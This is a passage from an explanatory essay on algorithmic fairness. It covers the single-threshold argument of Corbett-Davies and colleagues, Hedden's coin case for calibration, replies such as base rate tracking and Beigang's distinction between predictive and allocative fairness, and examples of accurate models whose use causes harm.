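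Planners often want to see the whole frontier before they choose a weight. Fallah and colleagues derived a guarantee that covers every weight at once, so it still holds if the planner chooses after comparing the fitted models. The largest gap between intended and actual group errors shrinks roughly in proportion to the inverse square root of each group's sample size. A large sample from one group cannot make up for a small sample from the other, because the model at each end of the frontier learns from only one group.

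## Whether the best possible predictor is the right standard of fairness

A planner who gives up accuracy for fairness must think that the most accurate model needs correcting, and some researchers deny that it does. In the worked example of groups A and B, the Bayes-optimal model flags 16% of the people without the outcome in group A and 2.6% in group B. No amount of extra data would change those rates, a statistical claim that anyone can check with arithmetic.

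Optimal predictions do not by themselves make the gap fair. Suppose the outcome is a violent offence and a court detains everyone the model flags. A person in group A who would never have reoffended can accept every number in the example and still ask why harmless people in group A go to jail six times as often as harmless people in group B. To defend the gap as fair, the court also needs a moral premise, such as that holding everyone to the same standard of risk is fair.

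### The argument for a single threshold

Corbett-Davies and colleagues defend that premise by working out what each decision is worth. Let r be a defendant's true risk of reoffending. Releasing someone who would not reoffend has a benefit $b_{00}$, and releasing someone who would has a cost $c_{01}$. Detaining someone who would reoffend has a benefit $b_{11}$, and detaining someone who would not has a cost $c_{10}$. The expected values are

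$$u(\text{release}) = b_{00}(1-r) - c_{01}\,r, \qquad u(\text{detain}) = b_{11}\,r - c_{10}(1-r).$$

As r rises, release becomes less valuable and detention more so. Detention is at least as good as release when

$$r \ge \frac{b_{00} + c_{10}}{b_{00} + b_{11} + c_{01} + c_{10}}.$$

If only the cost of detention and the value of preventing a crime matter, the risk threshold for detention is the cost divided by the value. A society willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime should detain everyone whose risk is at least 25%.

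The formula does not include group membership. The rule picks the better action for each person, so it maximizes the benefit from decisions about each group as well as the total benefit. Corbett-Davies and colleagues add that the consequences of these decisions often stay within a community. For example, most victims of violent crime know the offender, and a borrower who defaults pays fees and damages their own credit record.

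They use defendants in Broward County to illustrate the harm of departing from the rule. If the best threshold is 25%, equalising false positive rates would require a threshold of about 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The 2018 paper prints these figures the other way round, but the harms it describes fit only this order.) The court would detain some white defendants whose risk does not justify it. It would also release some Black defendants whose risk does justify detention, and their victims would mostly come from their own communities.

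The argument also has a legal side. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against an employer that promoted only workers with a high school diploma. The requirement sharply limited how many Black employees qualified and had little to do with job performance. If the diploma had been necessary for the job, the same disparity would have been legal. Corbett-Davies and colleagues reason that a single threshold on true risk creates no unjustified disparity, because any other rule detains more people for the same level of public safety.

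The derivation assumes that a given decision is equally harmful for everyone. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that detaining a single parent may do more harm than detaining someone without children. If it does twice as much harm, the 25% threshold becomes 50% for single parents, and the best rule treats equally risky people differently.

It also assumes that the decision-maker can take the better action for everyone. If a bank has more qualified applicants than money to lend, a single stricter cut-off still produces the largest total benefit, but no longer the largest benefit for each group. One more loan in group A means one fewer in group B, so someone has to decide which group's welfare comes first.

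The value of a decision about one person must also not depend on decisions about others. University admissions break this condition if every student benefits from a diverse class. Hiring may break it too. In one theoretical model, separate thresholds can encourage an under-represented group to invest in training until employers no longer need separate thresholds. Finally, the decision-maker must care only about average results, but a cautious one might prefer a smaller, more certain benefit. Corbett-Davies and colleagues list these limits themselves and call a single threshold a natural starting point.

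Even if every assumption holds, the derivation concerns how much benefit a rule produces, while the person in group A was asking how the court distributes the burden. A principle from Loi, Herlitz and Heidari's *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions* helps locate the disagreement. It says a decision rule is unfair if people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes have different prospects. If a person's risk justifies detention, the optimal rule satisfies this principle, because it jails everyone with a risk of 0.8. If only actual reoffending could justify detention, the rule violates the principle, because people who would not reoffend are equal in the relevant respect but have different chances of being jailed.

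### Hedden's coins

The philosopher Brian Hedden (2021) argues for a similar view of error rates without adding up costs and benefits. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, he describes a perfectly fair predictor and checks which fairness criteria it violates. If a perfectly fair predictor can violate a criterion, that criterion is not necessary for fairness.

In Hedden's case, each person receives a coin at random, labeled with its exact probability of landing heads, and is then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. The predictor uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. The label is clearly the right evidence, and the predictor ignores the room. It is Bayes-optimal, since no other method could do better, even one that also used the room.

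Suppose each room has 20 people, and the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply:

| | Room 1 | Room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Base rate of heads | 50% | 50% |
| Average score of people whose coin lands heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people whose coin lands tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
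| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Share of heads predictions that are right | 75% | 60% |
| Share of tails predictions that are right | 87.5% | 60% |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Error rate | 20% | 40% |
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted heads divided by actual heads | 1.2 | 1 |

Of the eleven criteria Hedden considers, the predictor satisfies only calibration within groups. It violates the other ten, which require the two rooms to have equal values in the last ten rows of the table. The values differ because Room 1 has more clear-cut cases, not because of the base rates, which are equal. This is another example of infra-marginality.

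A critic might say that the predictor is fair only because nothing depends on its predictions. Hedden replies that this concedes that the predictor is fair, and that one could attach payoffs to the predictions without making anyone's treatment depend on their room. Beliefs can also be objectionable in themselves. In 1995 the Black historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner at a club when a woman handed him her coat check and asked him to fetch her coat. Some philosophers think she wronged him by assuming he was staff, whatever she did next.

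Hedden's argument does not depend on coins. He also imagines randomly dividing people between two rooms and using a perfectly calibrated algorithm to predict whether they will reoffend or default on loans. The algorithm's error rates may differ between the rooms. Society may already have treated some of these people unjustly, but the algorithm does not treat anyone unfairly because of their room.

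Hedden's conclusion is about predictions, so it doesn't by itself defend a single threshold. Hedden says that a fair predictor can feed into unfair decisions. One possible remedy Hedden mentions is to set different risk thresholds for different groups, which Corbett-Davies and colleagues' basic argument opposes. A court could therefore accept the coin argument completely and still need to justify its decisions to the people in group A.

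### Whether people are like coins

*People are not coins* (Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) accepts that Hedden's predictor is fair but doubts its relevance to machine learning. We can estimate a coin's chance of landing heads by tossing that coin a thousand times. A person lives from 50 to 60 only once, so researchers estimate a 50-year-old's risk of dying of cancer in that decade by following a thousand other people of the same age. COMPAS and most other predictive models likewise base their predictions about a person on what other people did.

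Viganò and colleagues think this difference matters morally because people have a claim to be treated as individuals. An insurer respects that claim when it bases a customer's premium on the customer's own driving record, but not when it uses the accidents of other people of the same age and sex, because the customer is then paying for how strangers drive.

Other reasons can outweigh the claim. An emergency doctor, for example, may use statistics about patients of the same race if this improves the patient's chance of survival. But Viganò and colleagues argue that predictions from other people's data need a justification that coin labels do not. That justification may require the harm from mistakes to be proportionate across groups, and equal true and false positive rates might achieve this. Viganò and colleagues do not claim to know which criterion is right. Hertweck (2023) summarizes the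 paper as contesting the relevance of Hedden's argument, not its correctness.

Hedden's version without coins weakens this reply. An algorithm that predicts loan defaults may well have learned from other people's records, and its error rates can still differ between rooms to which people were randomly assigned, without treating anyone unfairly because of their room. If judging people by others' records wrongs them, it wrongs people in both rooms, and equal error rates would not make the judgement any more individual.

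Viganò and colleagues anticipate part of this objection and answer that a criterion can determine whether a questionable practice is acceptable overall even if it does not remove what was questionable about the practice. Their argument then depends on the idea of proportionate harm, which needs its own defence. A possible defence is that proportion matters for races and sexes, which have a history of oppression, and not for rooms. Hedden grants that rooms have no such history, so the coin case does not refute a criterion limited to groups with one.

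### Whether calibration is the right survivor

Calibration holds in the coin case, but that alone does not prove that fairness requires it. Hedden argues for requiring it on the grounds that, without calibration, the same score would be different evidence about people in different groups. Hellman similarly says in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that equal predictive accuracy ensures that a score means the same thing for each group. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen is not persuaded, because people do not think that a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring entails unfair bias.

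A group-blind optimum may not be calibrated within each group. When blindness and calibration conflict, Hedden would rather give up blindness, which favours the group-aware optimum.

Another proposal is to replace calibration. According to *Reevaluating COMPAS*, the philosopher Benjamin Eva (2022) argues that a weak form of calibration, which matches sufficiency, is not enough for fairness. Eva proposes a necessary condition called base rate tracking, which requires the difference between the groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates.

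If a designer in the worked example raises every score of 0.8 to 1, people with the same score still have the same risk in both groups, so sufficiency holds. But the average scores are now 58% in group A and 25% in group B, a difference of 33 points, while the base rates differ by only 27. The scores exaggerate the difference between the groups, which base rate tracking detects and sufficiency does not.

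A group-aware optimum satisfies base rate tracking because its average score in each group equals the base rate, but a group-blind optimum can violate it. In the flu example, the group-blind scores average about 40% in city 1 and 20% in city 2, although the base rates are 50% and 10%. The redlining bank also satisfies base rate tracking, since its scores are calibrated for both groups, so the criterion cannot be sufficient for fairness either.

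Relaxing calibration to base rate tracking does not end the conflict with equal error rates. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) proves that base rate tracking is strictly weaker than calibration, but is still compatible with equal true and false positive rates only in trivial cases.

### Separating predictions from decisions

Beigang (2022), in *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness*, argues that many disputes arise because researchers apply one criterion to both predictions and decisions. Beigang distinguishes predictions that are biased against a group from decision rules that distribute a good unjustly, and tests a rule by asking how it would distribute the good if every prediction were correct.

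In one of Beigang's examples, a university admits the applicants who a model predicts will succeed. The model classifies all eight applicants correctly, and the university admits two of the four without dyslexia and one of the four with it. If dyslexia should not affect anyone's chance of admission, these decisions are unfair. A better model would not help, because this one makes no mistakes, but a lower cut-off for applicants with dyslexia might.

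In another example, the authorities decide whom to monitor using a model that predicts crime only from where people live. The model gives a probability of 0.2 in one neighbourhood and 0.8 in the other. Half the white people and half the non-white people commit crimes, but most non-white people live in the higher-scoring neighbourhood. Among people who commit no crime, the average score is 0.2 for white people and 0.5 for non-white people. Beigang, who uses equal error rates as the test of bias here, concludes that the model is biased and recommends making it more accurate for non-white people.

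Hedden's argument supports the opposite conclusion if residents of each neighbourhood have the stated risk regardless of ethnicity. The model would then be optimal given its one input, and unequal error rates would not make it unfair. The better complaint would be that the authorities considered only an address.

Beigang's test for decision rules assumes perfect predictions, so it leaves out the mistakes that even a Bayes-optimal model makes. The test for predictions therefore has to cover who bears those mistakes, but Beigang leaves the choice of that test open. The optimal model in the worked example fails a test of equal error rates but passes a test of calibration. If calibration is the test and detention should depend only on reoffending, both the model and the decision rule pass, despite false positive rates of 16% and 2.6%.

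*Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination* (Hinsch, 2026) divides the subject differently, proposing equal predictive values as the only criterion of a fair procedure and adding separate requirements of distributive justice. Hedden's coin reader would fail the procedural criterion, since its heads predictions are right 75% of the time in one room and 60% in the other. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz, in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, hold that fairness concerns the consequences of decisions, not predictions. This dispute is partly about words, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* leaves open which complaints belong under "fairness" and which under "justice".

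### Ideal cases and an unjust world

Political philosophers distinguish ideal theory, the study of what justice would require in a society that works as it should, from non-ideal theory, the study of what to do in an unjust one. Hedden's case is ideal in almost every respect, because people get their coins at random, the labels are exact, and nobody has oppressed the people in Room 2. Hedden admits that COMPAS is different but replies that one case is enough to show that a criterion is not necessary for fairness.

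This is logically correct. But an auditor usually wants to make the reverse inference, that nobody has been treated unfairly because a gap would remain at the optimum. The coin case does not support that inference. People judge the coin reader fair because they know how it works and where the coins came from, and an auditor of a secret risk score may know neither. Hedden accepts that a violated criterion can be evidence of unfairness, such as hidden use of group membership. The strength of that evidence depends on the base rates and on how many clear cases each group has.

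Ideal assumptions also affect which remedy to choose. Hedden compares a fair algorithm to a congestion charge that burdens poor drivers most. A government could exempt them, but it would do better to keep the charge simple and cut taxes for low earners. Similarly, society might keep an accurate predictor and address injustice through reparations or court reform. Hedden concedes that such measures may be politically impossible, and a company that sells risk scores cannot enact them. In that case, changing the predictor may be the best option left, and Hedden thinks there is sometimes good reason to modify or abandon even a fair one.

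*On the Site of Predictive Justice* (Lazar and Stone, 2023) argues that predictive models are themselves subject to standards of justice, which can depend on context and need not be idealised. On this view, a developer cannot leave every moral question to whoever uses the model. The paper disagrees both with people who want engineers to care only about model performance and with people who want them to build just societies.

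### When injustice produces the base rates

Discrimination in schools, jobs and housing may have raised one group's risk. This differs from label bias because the records may be accurate. Someone could accept the risk estimate and still object that people already harmed by injustice now also face a greater chance of jail. Corbett-Davies and colleagues defend algorithms that measure current risk accurately, but their defence does not answer this objection.

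How strong this objection is depends on what follows a positive prediction. When a hospital gives extra care to high-risk patients, accurate predictions send more help to a group that injustice has made ill. But accurate predictions add to the harm if a court uses them to detain high-risk people. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that courts have options besides release and detention, including rehabilitation. They also accept that lenders might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run by setting different standards for different groups.

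Beigang gives an example in which the choice of what to predict causes the injustice. An employer correctly predicts that applicants whose parents already work for the company will be more profitable, since they learn its ways sooner. Few non-Christian applicants have such a parent, often because their families immigrated recently. If equally talented and diligent people should have equal chances, hiring by predicted profit is unjust, and it would be just as unjust with a Bayes-optimal model.

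Zhang (2022), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, objects more broadly that most well-known statistical criteria equalise some form of accuracy, and that equal accuracy does not ensure equal justice.

### Accurate models that cause harm

A model's predictions can also change the outcomes it predicts. Pfohl and colleagues write that fairness depends on how a model's use affects people, rather than being an inherent property of the model, and that even accurate models can do harm. Their references include *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2025).

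For example, suppose a hospital treats everyone who has a certain cancer. Half of the patients have fast-growing tumours and half have slow-growing ones. With treatment, 60% of patients with fast-growing tumours and 30% of those with slow-growing ones die within two years. A model learns these risks exactly. The doctors decide that treatment is futile when the predicted risk is above 50%, so they stop treating patients with fast-growing tumours, and 80% of those patients now die within two years.

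The decision causes 20 extra deaths for every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, because the doctors needed to know whom the treatment would help and the model predicted only who would die. Yet the model's AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75, because patients with high scores now die even more often. A calibration check would detect a change, but if the developers retrain the model on the new records, it returns 0.8 for these patients and is Bayes-optimal again. If fast-growing tumours are more common in one group, that group suffers most of the extra deaths, and an analyst could mistake the result for a natural difference in risk.

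This is why Pfohl and colleagues limit their results to settings where accurate prediction serves fairness. They say this assumption can be justified when the effect of an intervention rises or falls steadily with risk and nothing limits how many people can receive it. They leave open when it is morally justified to predict outcomes that differ between populations and to adjust for those differences.

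Both conditions can easily fail. Suppose a hospital has 500 places in a programme for groups A and B, and the programme lowers a risk of 0.8 to 0.78 and a risk of 0.4 to 0.2, but doesn't change a risk of 0.1. Giving the places to the 500 people with the highest risk would prevent 10 bad outcomes. Giving them to 500 people with a risk of 0.4 would prevent 100, even though the model's probabilities are exactly right.
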